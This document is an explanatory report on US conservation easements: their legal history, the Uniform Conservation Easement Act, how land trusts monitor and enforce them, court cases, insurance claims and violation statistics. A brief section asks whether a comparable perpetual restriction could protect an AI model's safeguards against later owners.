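# Conservation easements as perpetual restrictions held by a third party, and whether AI models and compute could carry one

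## What is a conservation easement, and why did it take a statute to make one last?

A conservation easement is a recorded limit on the use of land, made for a conservation purpose and enforceable by a holder that does not own the land. The holder is usually a land trust, a charity that protects land by owning it or holding easements over it, but public agencies hold easements too. The landowner keeps the land and may farm it, live on it, sell it or leave it to heirs, but neither they nor any later owner may use it in ways the easement forbids.

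Suppose a farmer owns 200 acres at the edge of a growing town. The farmer signs a deed that gives a local land trust the right to prevent building on the fields, and the trust files the deed in the county land records. The farmer continues to farm the land. Twenty years later, the farmer's daughter sells the farm to a buyer who wants to put up ten houses. The trust can sue to stop the construction. The buyer never promised the trust anything, but the daughter could sell only what she had inherited, which was a farm without the right to build on it.

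A contract would not do this, because it ordinarily binds only the people who make it. WeConservePA's *The Nature of the Conservation Easement and the Document Granting It*, a guide from a Pennsylvania land conservation association, compares the farmer's deed to the deed that transfers a house. The farmer's deed splits ownership of the land into two interests: the farmer's remaining ownership, and the holder's power to block uses that conflict with the easement's purposes. Property lawyers call the holder's power a servitude, a right or duty that "runs with" the land, meaning that it passes automatically to later owners.

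Korngold (2009), in *Private Conservation Easements*, describes a real case of this kind from Maine. The owners of a 100-acre property had given the Windham Land Trust an easement that limited 85 acres to "residential recreational purposes". Later owners wanted to bring in paying guests for sleigh rides, skiing and fishing, and argued that they needed the income to maintain the roads and the pond. The trust sued, the state's attorney general joined the suit to seek enforcement, and in 2009 Maine's highest court ruled for the trust. It read the phrase as covering recreation by people who lived on the unrestricted 15 acres, not a business serving outsiders. These owners had agreed to the easement when they bought the property, which made the case easier, but a properly recorded easement also binds a buyer who never agreed to it.

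### Who may do what

The owner keeps possession of the land and may use it in any way the easement does not restrict. Many deeds reserve the owner's right to build certain structures, such as another house or a barn, and some add duties, such as following sound farming practices. An easement that protects a view or a habitat does not necessarily give the public access to the land.

The holder may inspect the property, and may ask a court to stop a forbidden use or to make the owner repair any damage it caused. The holder has no right to farm the land or live there.

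A deed may also give a second charity or public body a third-party right of enforcement, which lets that body sue to enforce the easement without holding it. Cheever and McLaughlin (2015), in *An Introduction to Conservation Easements in the United States*, give the example of a small local land trust that holds an easement and a state-wide or national trust that can enforce it if the local trust lacks the money or expertise.

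The last party is the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. At least seven states, including Maine and Virginia, expressly allow the attorney general to enforce an easement, and in others the power may come from the general law of charities. This power matters most when the holder fails to enforce the easement. Korngold argues that attorneys general should step in more often in such cases, but concedes that they have few staff for it. In Illinois, anyone who owns land within 500 feet of the restricted property may also sue.

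### What stood in the way at common law

For most of the history of the common law (the rules that judges have built up case by case), courts would not reliably enforce a right like the one the farmer gave away. Judges were used to servitudes between neighbours, such as a right of way across the next field, which benefits a particular piece of land and passes with that land from owner to owner. The farmer's easement differs from these in several ways.

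A land trust holds its easement "in gross", meaning as an organisation rather than as the owner of neighbouring land. According to Cheever and McLaughlin, courts historically struck down most private land-use restrictions of this type because judges thought they made land harder to sell. Even a right that bound the landowner who granted it might not bind later owners. According to *Conservation Easements in Colorado*, the traditional American view was that a conservation easement in gross was a personal right that its holder could not transfer. On that view, a land trust that shut down could not pass its easements to a successor.

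The easement is also negative. It lets the holder prevent something on another's land but, unlike a right of way, gives no right to do anything there. Courts accepted only a few negative easements, such as a neighbour's right to stop a building that would block light, air or a view. The right to protect woodpecker habitat by stopping an owner from dividing up a forest was not among them.

A landowner could instead make a covenant, which is a promise about the use of land. For a covenant to bind later owners, many courts required that it "touch and concern" land, which roughly meant that it had to affect people as landowners and not merely as individuals. The farmer's promise plainly affects the farm, but its benefit is harder to tie to land, because a land trust with an office in town and no land nearby has no property that the promise improves.

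Before the statutes, Cheever and McLaughlin report, landowners commonly gave the holder outright ownership of a small "anchor" parcel along with the easement. Lawyers used this workaround so that the holder counted as a neighbour and the easement as a benefit to that parcel.

Some courts relaxed the old rules themselves. WeConservePA traces the validity of Pennsylvania's early easements to an appellate decision of 1956, well before the state had a conservation easement statute. In 1991 the highest court of Massachusetts declined to apply the rules to a restriction that the state held for the public's benefit, and in 2005 Virginia's highest court upheld an easement that a nonprofit had received fifteen years before that state's statute. But a landowner in 1960 could not have counted on either of these last two results, because both courts relied on a public policy in favour of conservation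 that their legislatures had written into law by the time of the decisions.

### The reasons behind the old rules

These rules addressed a fair question, which Browder asks at the start of *Running Covenants and Public Policy*: why should anyone be bound by a promise that someone else made? Judges had two main worries.

One concern was notice, meaning whether a buyer could find out about the restriction. A buyer who sees a track across a field can guess that a neighbour has a right to use it, but a prohibition leaves no mark on the ground, and its holder may have an office a hundred miles away. If buyers cannot discover such limits, buying land becomes riskier and land becomes harder to trade.

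The other worry was that an owner who restricts land for ever limits the freedom of later generations, whose needs nobody can predict. Korngold (2007), in *Resolving the Intergenerational Conflicts of Real Property Law*, treats this as a conflict between generations, with free markets and personal autonomy at stake. A rule that only neighbours could hold restrictions limited the problem, since neighbours are easy to find and have their own reasons to renegotiate. An organisation that exists to keep the restriction in place has far less reason to do so.

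Public records can address the first worry but not the second, because a buyer who knows about an easement is still bound by it. Legislatures therefore had to decide which restrictions were worth the loss of freedom and whom to trust to hold them.

### From parkways to statutes in every state

Conservation easements were in use before they had that name. In the 1880s, public authorities in Boston acquired rights over private land beside parkways designed by the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted. During the 1930s and 1940s, the National Park Service bought scenic easements over almost 1,500 acres along the Blue Ridge Parkway in Virginia and North Carolina, and over another 4,500 acres along the Natchez Trace Parkway further south. It stopped in the 1950s. Cheever and McLaughlin attribute this to friction with landowners and difficulty in policing the easements and persuading courts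 to order owners to comply. The federal government had trouble enforcing these rights even though it held the adjoining parkway.

At the end of that decade the journalist William Whyte popularised the term "conservation easement" and urged wider use of such easements. California passed an early statute in 1959 and New York followed in 1960, both concerned with acquisitions by public bodies. A broader Massachusetts statute of 1969 authorised "conservation restrictions" that would keep land in a natural, scenic or open condition or in farm or forest use. It declared them interests in land and allowed charities as well as public bodies to acquire them. Federal highway funding rules encouraged other states to pass statutes, because from 1965 a state had to spend 3% of its highway construction funds on landscaping and scenic improvement or lose that share. By 1979 forty states had some form of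 easement statute.

The state statutes varied a good deal. In 1981 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for state legislatures, published a standard version, the *Uniform Conservation Easement Act*. By the Conference's count, twenty-three states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by 2015. Cheever and McLaughlin add Georgia and Oklahoma to that list. Other states borrowed parts of the Act. Wyoming was the last state to pass a conservation easement statute of any kind, in 2005.

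### The Uniform Conservation Easement Act

The Act's first section defines a conservation easement as a nonpossessory interest in land that imposes limits or duties for one of a list of purposes. The list is broad, covering natural, scenic and open land; farming, forestry and recreation; natural resources; air and water quality; and historic or archaeological sites. The Act does not protect easements made for any other purpose.

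The same section limits holders to public bodies with power to hold interests in land and charities whose purposes include conservation of the kinds the Act covers. Almost every state follows this rule, although North Carolina also allows for-profit holders if their purposes include conservation or historic preservation. Cheever and McLaughlin think legislatures gave up the old objections to restrictions held in gross only in return for some assurance that the restrictions would benefit the public.

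Under Section 2, the holder acquires no rights or duties until it accepts the easement and the acceptance is recorded, so a landowner cannot impose obligations on a charity without its agreement. Existing rights in the land, such as a mortgage or a claim to the minerals beneath it, keep their priority unless their owners consent to the easement. An easement is perpetual unless the deed says otherwise, but some states have changed this default. California, Florida and Hawaii require conservation easements to be perpetual. In Kansas, an easement ends when the person who granted it dies, unless the deed says otherwise, and North Dakota limits easements to 99 years.

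Section 3 gives standing, the legal right to bring a claim in court, to the owner, the holder, any body with a third-party right of enforcement, and anyone authorised by other state law, which is usually how the attorney general gets standing. The section also preserves courts' power to modify or end an easement under general principles of law and equity. The drafters' comments connect that power with the law of charitable trusts, including the doctrine of cy pres, which lets a court redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose has become impossible or impracticable.

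Section 4 of the Act explicitly removes several common-law obstacles. An easement is valid even if it is not attached to neighbouring land, it is negative, its benefit does not touch or concern any land, or one holder has assigned it to another. In *The Uniform Conservation Easement Act*, Burnett (2013), a member of the drafting committee, describes removing these obstacles as the Act's relatively narrow purpose and considers it very successfully achieved. But he thinks the Act's simplicity may prove a weakness as well as a strength, depending on how courts read it.

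### Recording, tax and scale

Recording an easement addresses the concern that a later buyer might not know about it. The holder files the deed in the public land records, usually at the county office, where the file for each property shows earlier sales, mortgages and easements. A buyer's lawyer or title company searches those records before the sale, so the buyer learns of the restriction in time to offer a lower price or withdraw, and cannot later claim not to have known. This works well for a single parcel, but it makes easements hard to count, because the records sit in separate county offices and most states keep no central register.

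Federal tax law has done much to spread conservation easements. An owner who gives a qualifying perpetual easement to a public body or charity may deduct its value from taxable income, subject to limits based on the owner's income. For example, an easement that cuts a property's value from $10 million to $7 million supports a $3 million deduction. Congress reserved the deduction for perpetual restrictions, which helps explain why about 81% of the easements in the national database in 2015 had no end date.

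Published totals often mix easements with other kinds of protection. In *Gaining Ground*, its report on the 2020 census, the Land Trust Alliance, the land trusts' national association, counts 1,281 active land trusts and 61.1 million acres protected by all methods. Easements cover 20.2 million of those acres, up from 12.8 million in 2010. Land trusts own another 8.5 million acres outright. They acquired 13.1 million more and transferred them to other owners, and they protected most of the remainder by other means. The Alliance plans to release the next census results in fall 2026, according to *About the Census*.

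The 20.2 million acres leave out easements that public agencies hold. Jessica Owley, a law professor at the University of Miami, puts the total for all holders at more than forty million acres, nearly the area of Washington State, in a chapter abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Owley on Resilient Conservation Servitudes* (2026). Nobody has counted that total parcel by parcel. The National Conservation Easement Database already estimated 40 million acres a decade ago, when it had records for only 22.2 million, and it stopped active updates in January 2025 for lack of funding.

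### The same question for AI

The owner of an AI system may have reason to want what the farmer wanted, a restriction that binds later owners. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, for instance by planning a coup or rigging an election, and wants that safeguard to outlast its own control of the company. A promise by the present directors may not be enough. Their successors could abandon the policy, a buyer of the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, and a new majority shareholder could order the same retraining even if the company had sold nothing. The farmer dealt with a similar risk by giving an outside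 body a right that every later owner had to respect. Even for land, which cannot be copied or moved, that right became dependable only after legislatures changed the law. Could a developer give an outside steward a comparable right over model weights or compute, one that no later owner could lift?

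## How does a land trust hold and enforce an easement?

The farmer's easement has no end date, so the land trust that accepted it must indefinitely monitor the 200 acres, answer owners' requests, and go to court if an owner builds where the deed forbids it. Most of this work is routine record-keeping, but the outcome of a lawsuit decades later can depend on how well the trust did it.

### The baseline report

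When the farmer grants the easement, the trust records the land's condition in a baseline report with a written description, maps and photographs. The report would show the open fields, the house and barns, and where the woods begin. The farmer and the trust both sign it. If a later owner clears part of the woods, a court can use the report to compare the land with its earlier state.

The trust may not alter the original report after it is signed, so it adds dated supplements when the land or the easement changes, for example after a flood, the construction of a new house or a change to the deed's terms. Under the Land Trust Alliance's *Stewardship Compiled Guidance*, which explains the national association's standards for its members, trusts should store these supplements with the original and ask the current owner to sign them.

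The trust also records the deed, and some states require wider notice. The *Virginia Conservation Easement Act* (1988) requires whoever records an easement to send certified copies to the local tax office, the state conservation department and the Virginia Outdoors Foundation, a public body that holds easements itself.

### Yearly monitoring

The Alliance's standards require a trust to inspect each property at least once per calendar year. On the farm, a staff member or volunteer would tell the owner the date in advance, walk the fields with a map and the baseline report, and photograph any changes. The inspector then files a report listing the date, their name, the state of the land and any possible violation. The visit also reminds the owner that the easement exists.

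Walking works well for a small farm but not for a large forest. The Society for the Protection of New Hampshire Forests used to fly over all its easements, but this became impractical once it had more than 500. It now buys new aerial images every year, and its staff overlay the easement boundaries and look for changes. The Columbia Land Conservancy in New York still flies over every property each year, usually in a single day, and visits half of them on the ground.

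A trust can easily see a new house from above, but not cleared undergrowth beneath a forest canopy. Trusts that monitor from the air must therefore also visit on the ground at least once every five years, and the Land Trust Alliance warns them not to rely on satellite images alone.

Events such as logging, construction or a sale call for an extra visit. New owners need particular attention because they may have seen the easement among the sale papers without discussing it with the trust. An early meeting lets the trust explain the limits before the owner hires a builder. Some sellers also ask the trust to certify that the property complies with the easement, which gives the trust a chance to find problems while the seller can still fix them.

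### Notice and approval

Easement deeds often require the owner to notify the trust, or get its approval, before doing certain things. Suppose the farmer reserved the right to build one more house. An owner who wants to build it sends the plans to the trust, which checks the size and location against the deed and replies in writing. The trust inspects the site during construction and adds the finished house to the baseline file.

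The Land Trust Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025) warns that if a trust's approval sets no limits on access roads and utility lines, the trust may have little recourse when the owner extends them.

A trust can also lose its say over a proposal by failing to answer it. In the 2014 article *Enforcing Perpetual Conservation Easements Against Third-Party Violators*, Jay, a lawyer who represents easement holders, quotes a Colorado deed that let the owner build footpaths in places the trust had approved. If the trust did not respond to a proposal within 30 days, the deed treated the path as approved.

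### Responding to a breach

If the inspector finds a pile of old tyres in one of the farmer's fields, the trust normally photographs the pile, tells the owner which term of the easement it breaks, and asks the owner to remove it. If the owner does nothing, the trust sends firmer letters, then brings in a lawyer, and may propose mediation before it sues.

The Land Trust Alliance advises trusts to make no more than three friendly requests before applying more pressure. It describes the mistake of reminding an owner about a pile of tyres for three years and doing nothing more. Such delay suggests to other owners that the trust is not serious, and if the trust takes no action at all, the owner may later argue that it has waived its right to enforce. The response should still fit the breach, so a trust should respond less forcefully to an owner who forgets to give notice than to one who builds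 an illegal house.

A trust that sues usually asks for an injunction, a court order to stop or undo the forbidden activity. It may also ask for the cost of restoring the land, other damages and, where the deed or a statute allows, legal fees.

If work is already under way, the trust needs a preliminary injunction to stop it before trial. In New York, the trust must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, and that fairness favours stopping the work. In *Peconic Land Trust, Inc. v 341 Town Lane, LLC* (2026), the trust alleged that later owners of 5.9 acres of Long Island farmland, under easement since 1995, had cut scores of mature trees without notice and were trying to remove them. The Appellate Division, Second Department, upheld a preliminary injunction against removing vegetation in breach of the easement, but struck out a wider ban on all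 cutting, mowing and maintenance, which would have stopped farming that the easement might allow.

### A case about trees: Peconic Land Trust v. Salvatore

In another Long Island case, Max and Diane Salvatore granted the Peconic Land Trust an easement in 2002 that required them to give written notice before doing anything that could harm the land's environmental, scenic, open-space or farming values. In 2015 hundreds of trees came down, and nobody had told the trust beforehand.

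The trust won a ruling, without a trial, that the owners had broken the easement. In May 2025 the Appellate Division, Second Department, upheld that ruling in *Peconic Land Trust, Inc. v Salvatore* (2025). The court held that cutting the trees without written notice violated the easement, and upheld an order to restore the land to its earlier condition.

The parties then disagreed about what restoration required. The trust's expert estimated that the owners had removed 305 mature trees, and proposed planting 2,127 trees and more than 70,000 shrubs for $2,217,885. The owners' expert proposed 150 trees, 1,000 shrubs and 5,000 small plants for $351,613. In August 2025, the court chose the owners' plan in *Peconic Land Trust, Inc. v Salvatore* (Pastoressa, 2025).

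One reason was the lack of evidence about what had grown there before. The trust's expert had relied on old aerial photographs, which did not show the undergrowth, and on a visit to neighbouring land that she assumed was similar. The judge called the comparison speculative. He also found substantial errors in her cost figures and evidence that the woods were already growing back. A detailed ground survey from before the cutting could have recorded the undergrowth, though it would not have corrected the cost figures.

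The owners must pay for the restoration, which their own expert will supervise. Under the easement's fee clause, they must also pay $490,914 towards the trust's legal costs. Without that clause, the trust could have had to pay this amount itself despite winning the case. The legal bill was larger than the cost of the restoration, and the ruling came ten years after the cutting.

### How courts read disputed wording

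Owners and trusts often agree about what happened on the land but disagree about whether the deed allows it. According to the Land Trust Alliance, one owner argued that a 2,500-seat amphitheatre was an agricultural use because every performance would include 30 seconds about agriculture. That argument failed, but many disputes are closer, and the result can depend on whether doubts about the deed's meaning are resolved in favour of the owner or the trust.

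#### The presumption in favour of free use

In 2001 the owner of a farm of about 400 acres in Loudoun County, Virginia, gave an easement to Wetlands America Trust. A company called White Cloud Nine Ventures bought about half of the farm in 2008. It began to construct a building where an affiliated winery would store wine, make cheese and bread, and serve visitors in a tasting room. The easement allowed "farm buildings" but did not define them. The trust sued, alleging 14 violations, and lost on almost everything at trial.

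Virginia's highest court upheld the result in *Wetlands America Trust, Inc. v. White Cloud Nine Ventures, L.P.* Writing for the majority, Justice McClanahan (2016) applied an old common-law presumption in favour of the free use of land, under which courts resolve substantial doubt about a restriction's wording in the owner's favour. The trust argued that Virginia's conservation easement statute had displaced this rule. McClanahan replied that the statute did not mention how to interpret easements, and that the legislature must have seen the rule as a reason to write perpetual restrictions clearly.

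Besides the presumption, the trust had to overcome the deed's express permission for "commercial" and "industrial" farming, which supported the owner's broad reading of "farm building". The trust argued from the baseline report that even after a hundred years the land should look almost exactly as it had in 2001. The court rejected this because the easement protected permitted farming as well as conservation. The baseline report recorded the land's condition but could not take away a right the deed gave the owner.

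The ruling on soil is harder to defend. The easement prohibited building on "highly erodible areas" as identified by the US Department of Agriculture, whose maps showed such soil on the property. But the easement also let the owner grade land for permitted buildings, so the court held that the test applied to the soil after grading. On this reading, an owner could comply with the ban by grading an erodible site first. The trust had no evidence about the graded soil, and its soil expert had never visited the property.

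#### Reading for the conservation purpose

Two of the seven judges dissented. Justice Roush, joined by Senior Justice Lacy, argued that the old presumption reflected a dislike of this type of restriction, and that Virginia's constitution and statutes had favoured land conservation for decades. She would have resolved doubts in favour of the trust because it had received the easement and because doing so fit the policy of conserving land.

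In 2021 Virginia's legislature changed the rule to require courts to interpret an easement "in favor of achieving the conservation purposes for which it was created". The Code of Virginia's *§ 10.1-1705.1. Construction* (2021) applies the same rule to easements under the state's separate Open-Space Land Act. Stephen Lemon, a lawyer on the board of Virginia's United Land Trusts, says in the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Conservation Community Celebrates Passage of Bipartisan Easement Legislation* (2021) that the new rule favours the easement's purpose rather than either party. The rule should usually help the trust, since most disputes concern a limit on the owner.

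The new rule might not have changed every part of the White Cloud decision. The deed's express permission for commercial farming would still support the owner's case for the building. The soil ruling looks more vulnerable, because a court interpreting the deed to serve its conservation purpose would have a reason to base the soil test on the land as it was before bulldozing.

New York courts may resolve doubts about an easement's wording in a land trust's favor and still hold the trust to a heavy burden of proof. In the Salvatore case, the Appellate Division, Second Department repeated a rule that courts read an easement's terms most strongly against the person who granted it. A year later, in the 341 Town Lane case, the same court required anyone enforcing a land-use restriction to prove its existence and scope by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

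#### A clause that settles doubts in advance

A deed can also set its own rule of interpretation. In 2013 Nancy Tabor sold the federal government a permanent grassland easement over about 30 acres in Connecticut for $210,496. The land was three parcels that did not touch, and the deed generally prohibited the "division, partition or subdivision of the Property". In 2021 Tabor transferred two of the parcels to Walter Tabor and agreed to sell land that included the third to an outside buyer for $539,900. The agency that managed the easement ordered the Tabors to bring the parcels back under one owner within 90 days.

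The Tabors sued, arguing that the deed only stopped them from splitting up an individual parcel. They lost in the trial court and on appeal. In *Tabor v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that "the Property" meant all three parcels together, so selling one without the others would divide it. The judges added that even if the wording had been unclear, the deed required any ambiguity to be resolved in the government's favour. The judgment for the government left the ban on separate sales in force unless the government agreed to an exception. The decision is a summary order, so it does not bind courts in later cases.

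The clause about ambiguity could matter a great deal in another case. The trial court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023) discusses a 2015 Michigan bankruptcy case in which the easement also prohibited "any division or subdivision of the Property". The Michigan judge still allowed one parcel to be sold separately, because nothing in the easement suggested that the land must always have a single owner. The Connecticut court disagreed with that reasoning. A trust that wants all of the land to have one owner would do better to say so in the deed than to rely on the word "division".

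### Trespassers

People with no legal interest in the land can also damage it. A stranger who cuts trees on the farmer's land has made no promise to the trust, so the trust cannot sue for breach of contract. But Jay points out that almost every state treats an easement as a property interest, which anyone can injure, so the trust may be able to sue for trespass, nuisance or negligence, or under the state's easement statute.

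The trust and the landowner are usually safer suing a trespasser together. The owner may have claims that the trust lacks, and the trespasser might otherwise argue that the case cannot go ahead without the owner. Some deeds require the owner to join the trust's lawsuit or transfer their claim to the trust. Deeds also differ on whether the owner must repair damage caused by other people. Many make the owner responsible for damage by guests but not by trespassers, while others make the owner responsible for both.

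State law affects how much the trust can recover. Connecticut courts can award up to five times the cost of restoration when someone encroaches on protected open space. California lets holders recover both the cost of repairs and compensation for damage to what the easement protects, such as scenery or wildlife habitat.

The California rule was central to a dispute over a 2004 wildfire. A faulty splice in a power line at the Geysers, a geothermal field in northern California, started the fire, which burned about 4,600 acres under easements held by a Sonoma County public agency. The agency and several landowners sued Calpine, the energy company that controlled the line, for the cost of restoration and for lost habitat, scenery, timber and watershed functions. In 2011 Calpine's insurers agreed to pay $7.9 million, of which $3.77 million settled the county's claims. Calpine did not admit liability,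 and because the case settled, no court ruled on how to value the lost scenery and habitat.

Vermont authorities prosecuted two skiers who cut nearly a thousand trees on a mountain called Big Jay to make a ski trail more than 2,000 feet long. The state owned the land, and the Green Mountain Club, a hiking organisation, held an easement over it with a state conservation board. Employees of a nearby ski resort heard the chainsaws and reported the men. Both received felony convictions and had to pay restitution. By the time Jay wrote, the two easement holders had received about $10,000, although state officials valued the damaged timber at nearly $50,000. The convictions may deter others, but restoring the slope took years of work by the club, the state, the resort and volunteers.

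### Paying for enforcement

A trust must pay for all this work even though the property brings it no rent. Suppose monitoring the farm costs $1,000 a year, and the trust pays for it from an endowment, of which it can safely spend 4% each year. The trust then needs an endowment of $1,000 ÷ 0.04, or $25,000. If it can safely spend only 3%, it needs about $33,300. Costs also rise over time. With inflation at 3%, an endowment that pays out 4% must earn about 7% a year to keep up.

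None of that pays for a lawsuit. The Land Trust Alliance suggests that a trust without specialist insurance consider a legal reserve of at least $750,000, especially in states where cases are expensive. That is $15,000 per easement for a trust with 50 easements, but $150,000 per easement for a trust with five. Because few easements end up in court in any one year, sharing the risk makes sense, particularly for small trusts.

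#### Terrafirma

Land trusts share this risk through Terrafirma, an insurer the Alliance designed to help them pay to defend their land and easements. It is a risk retention group, meaning the organisations it insures also own it. More than 560 land trusts have joined. To enrol, a trust must meet certain standards, including monitoring each easement every calendar year.

Terrafirma pays up to $500,000 per claim. The Alliance knows of about 17 cases that cost more than this, not all of them insured by Terrafirma, so it suggests that insured trusts in expensive states add at least $100,000 to their own reserves.

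A trust insured by Terrafirma must notify it at the first sign of a possible problem, even if the trust still hopes to persuade the owner informally, or Terrafirma may refuse the claim as late. One trust with too few trained staff missed several serious violations, including extra houses, and wrongly assumed that some land clearing was permitted farming. As a result, it lost the chance to stop the building early and filed its claims two years late. Terrafirma refused them, and the trust had to pay for major litigation itself.

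#### Accreditation

Donors and landowners cannot easily tell whether a trust will do this work properly. The Land Trust Accreditation Commission offers some assurance by checking trusts against national standards. To apply for the first time, a trust must be able to document three years of monitoring its easements, and it must monitor them every year while it is accredited. When a trust finds a violation, its records must show that it acted promptly, upheld the easement's restrictions and gave nobody an improper private benefit.

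The Commission also examines finances and tells roughly 40% of applicants to improve the financial reports they give their boards. A trust with $500,000 in the bank, for instance, has no reserve for its own running costs if donors gave all of it for particular projects, even though the trust may appear secure.

More than 475 land trusts have earned accreditation, compared with the 1,281 active trusts the Alliance counted in 2020. Accreditation does not guarantee good enforcement. The Alliance, which promotes accreditation, reports that staff shortages are making it harder even for accredited trusts to resolve problems.

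#### Backup holders

An easement can outlast the organisation that holds it, so the deed may name another charity or public body to take over. Under Virginia's statute, if a holder ceases to exist and the deed names no replacement, the easement passes to the Virginia Outdoors Foundation, which may keep it or transfer it to another suitable holder. To hold an easement alone in Virginia, a charity must have had its main office in the state for at least five years or be an established national organisation with an office there. A newer land trust can hold one only jointly with a holder that qualifies.

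## How often are easements violated or challenged, and who wins?

Most of the evidence on easement violations comes from land trusts, through surveys and claims to Terrafirma, the insurer they own. It shows that trusts seldom lose outright when they take up a dispute. It is much weaker on how many violations occur, because it includes only those that trusts find and report.

### Two surveys of land trusts

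In 1999 the Land Trust Alliance ran a national survey of easement violations, and Melissa Danskin wrote up the results in its magazine. According to the contents page of *Saving Land, Winter 2000* (2000), few violations had reached court, but trusts should prepare to defend their easements in future. *Effects of disputes and easement violations on the cost-effectiveness of land conservation* (Schuster and Arcese, 2015) gives her numbers. Trusts reported 498 violations among 7,400 easements and resolved 383 of them without much effort. Of the 115 major violations, 94 ended without litigation and 21 led to lawsuits, all but one of which the trusts won. That is about one lawsuit for every 350 easements in total, not per year.

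Danskin also recorded who violated the easements. As Jay notes, the violators were successor owners, who acquired the land after the easement was made, in 19 of the 21 lawsuits and third parties in the other two. No lawsuit involved the person who had granted the easement. The successor owners' share is high given that many easements were only a few years old and much of the land probably still belonged to the original owners. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Problem with Easements* argues that low numbers of disputes should not be reassuring, since recent easements cover land that has yet to change hands.

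A study of the San Francisco Bay Area in the same year also covered the holders. According to Bay Nature magazine, it found that holders regularly visited only about half of the properties and that owners broke easement terms more readily than the researchers had expected. Private land trusts and one county district monitored their easements best, and state and federal agencies did so worst.

The next national survey, Rissman and Butsic's *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas* (2010), randomly sampled 311 members of the Land Trust Alliance, 205 of which answered by telephone in the summer of 2008. Of those 205 trusts, 97 (47%) had faced at least one legal challenge or violation. Among the 97, 17 had won in court at least once and 15 had recovered their expenses through negotiation, but 26 (27%) said that in at least one instance they would have considered legal action if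 they had had more money. Across the whole sample, 64% of trusts had no stewardship endowment and 37% had no paid staff.

The survey asked for details of major disputes, defined as those that cost a trust more than $5,000 apart from staff time. Only 23 trusts had faced one, but they reported 43 in total, at a combined cost of $1.6 million. The average cost was $37,700, and one dispute cost more than $400,000. Trusts said they had won 14, settled 21 and lost one, with 11 still unresolved. These outcomes add up to 47, four more than the number of disputes, so they are only approximate. About half of the resolved disputes ended within two years, while 15% lasted five years or more.

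Of the 43 major disputes, 25 concerned easements, or about one dispute for every 279 easements. The other 18 concerned land the trusts owned outright. Second-generation landowners were involved in 16 of the 25 easement disputes.

Rissman and Butsic found that a trust's budget and endowment per property did not predict whether it had faced a major dispute, although individual disputes cost more at trusts with larger endowments. They had expected richer trusts to report more disputes, since those trusts can afford to look for violations and pursue them. One explanation they offer is that well-funded trusts catch more violations but also prevent more. Another is that expensive disputes are rare and partly a matter of bad luck, which would support the case for sharing the risk through insurance.

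### What the insurer has recorded

Terrafirma has collected claims since 2013, so its record is longer and more regular than either survey's. In its November 2025 trends briefing, the Land Trust Alliance reports that claims rose from 1.9 per thousand insured parcels in 2013 to 16.7 in 2024, an increase of about 8.8-fold. Growth in the number of insured trusts does not explain the rise, because the rate is per parcel. Trusts own about 16% of the insured parcels.

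Claims that cost more than $5,000 to resolve rose more slowly, from 0.5 per thousand parcels in 2013 to 1.4 in 2022, or 2.8-fold. Some of the overall increase may therefore come from trusts reporting more small problems. The Land Trust Alliance encourages trusts to file placeholder claims before they know how serious a problem is. Trusts had submitted more than 3,400 claims by late 2025, according to the Alliance's *Tips from Terrafirma* (2025), but the insurer had paid towards only about a tenth of that number.

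Those payments came to over $9.2 million for more than 350 challenges between March 2013 and October 2025, or roughly $26,000 each. The Alliance puts the loss rate at about 1%. It also gives a breakdown by type of challenger, covering 314 of the claims:

| Challenger | Share of all claims filed | Covered claims | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor owner | 29% | 147 | $3,837,422 | $26,105 |
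| Third party | 48% | 124 | $2,633,362 | $21,236 |
| Original owner | 22% | 43 | $1,584,158 | $36,841 |

Successor owners still account for the largest share of the claims the insurer covers, at 47%, and for nearly half of the cost. Third parties, such as neighbours who build or cut trees across a boundary, file or provoke almost half of all claims but a smaller share of covered ones.

According to the Land Trust Alliance's *2024 Land Conservation Trends in Permanence* (2024), original owners caused few expensive disputes until around 2017, and their disputes increased sharply between 2019 and 2023. Both editions of the briefing report that these disputes cost 20% more to resolve than those with successor owners, but the averages in the table show a 41% difference. With only 43 claims in the group, a few costly cases could account for much of the gap.

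Someone who helped write an easement, or who knows the subject well, may still violate it. In a case that reached the Michigan Court of Appeals in 2022, the original grantor, who had served for several years on the board of a local land trust, split the protected property and sold half of it, although the easement prohibited divided ownership. The court upheld the prohibition.

Disputes over buildings and other structures are the most common, with 95 covered claims averaging about $19,000. The 58 disputes over cut vegetation cost about twice as much each because a trial requires detailed documentation and expert witnesses. Across all types, the Alliance says challenges to easements cost 60% more than challenges to land a trust owns, because easements are open to interpretation and harder to prove. In 2008, Rissman and Butsic found the reverse, with median costs of $14,500 for easements and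 $25,300 for owned land, but they had far fewer disputes to compare.

A small number of cases are far larger than average, and at least one has cost more than $3 million to defend. Some owners and neighbours now respond to enforcement with counterclaims for millions of dollars, alleging emotional distress or misrepresentation. The Alliance also reports that successor owners are taking cases to state supreme courts more often.

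### How far to trust a 1% loss rate

A 1% loss rate on about 350 challenges is three or four defeats. It does not mean that an easement holds 99 times out of 100 when someone breaks it.

Trusts choose which disputes to pursue. Staff told Rissman and Butsic that they weighed the cost of enforcement against what they expected to win, and one said that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with". Weak cases are therefore more likely to be settled or never pursued than lost. Trusts can also make real concessions when they settle. Terrafirma's limit of $500,000 per claim has been too low in five cases, and in one of them it influenced a trust's decision to settle for less than the damage. Even a clear victory may leave the land worse off. In the Salvatore case on Long Island, the trust won, but the court chose the owners' much cheaper replanting plan.

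The insurer also turns down about 30% of the claims it reviews. As of August 2025, 83% of its refusals involved a problem that was more than a few years old and that the trust had not addressed. These are the disputes a trust is most likely to lose, because the owner can argue that the trust accepted the situation. They probably do not count towards the loss rate. According to the Alliance's list of covered claims, no case has yet involved an unpermitted house. But that list omits the refused claims over extra houses that one trust reported two years late, which are among the most serious violations in the briefing.

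Insured trusts' yearly monitoring should help them find violations sooner and give them better evidence in court, so uninsured trusts may well do worse. Data from insured trusts could overstate or understate how common violations are across all trusts, because a careful trust prevents some violations but also discovers others that a careless one would miss.

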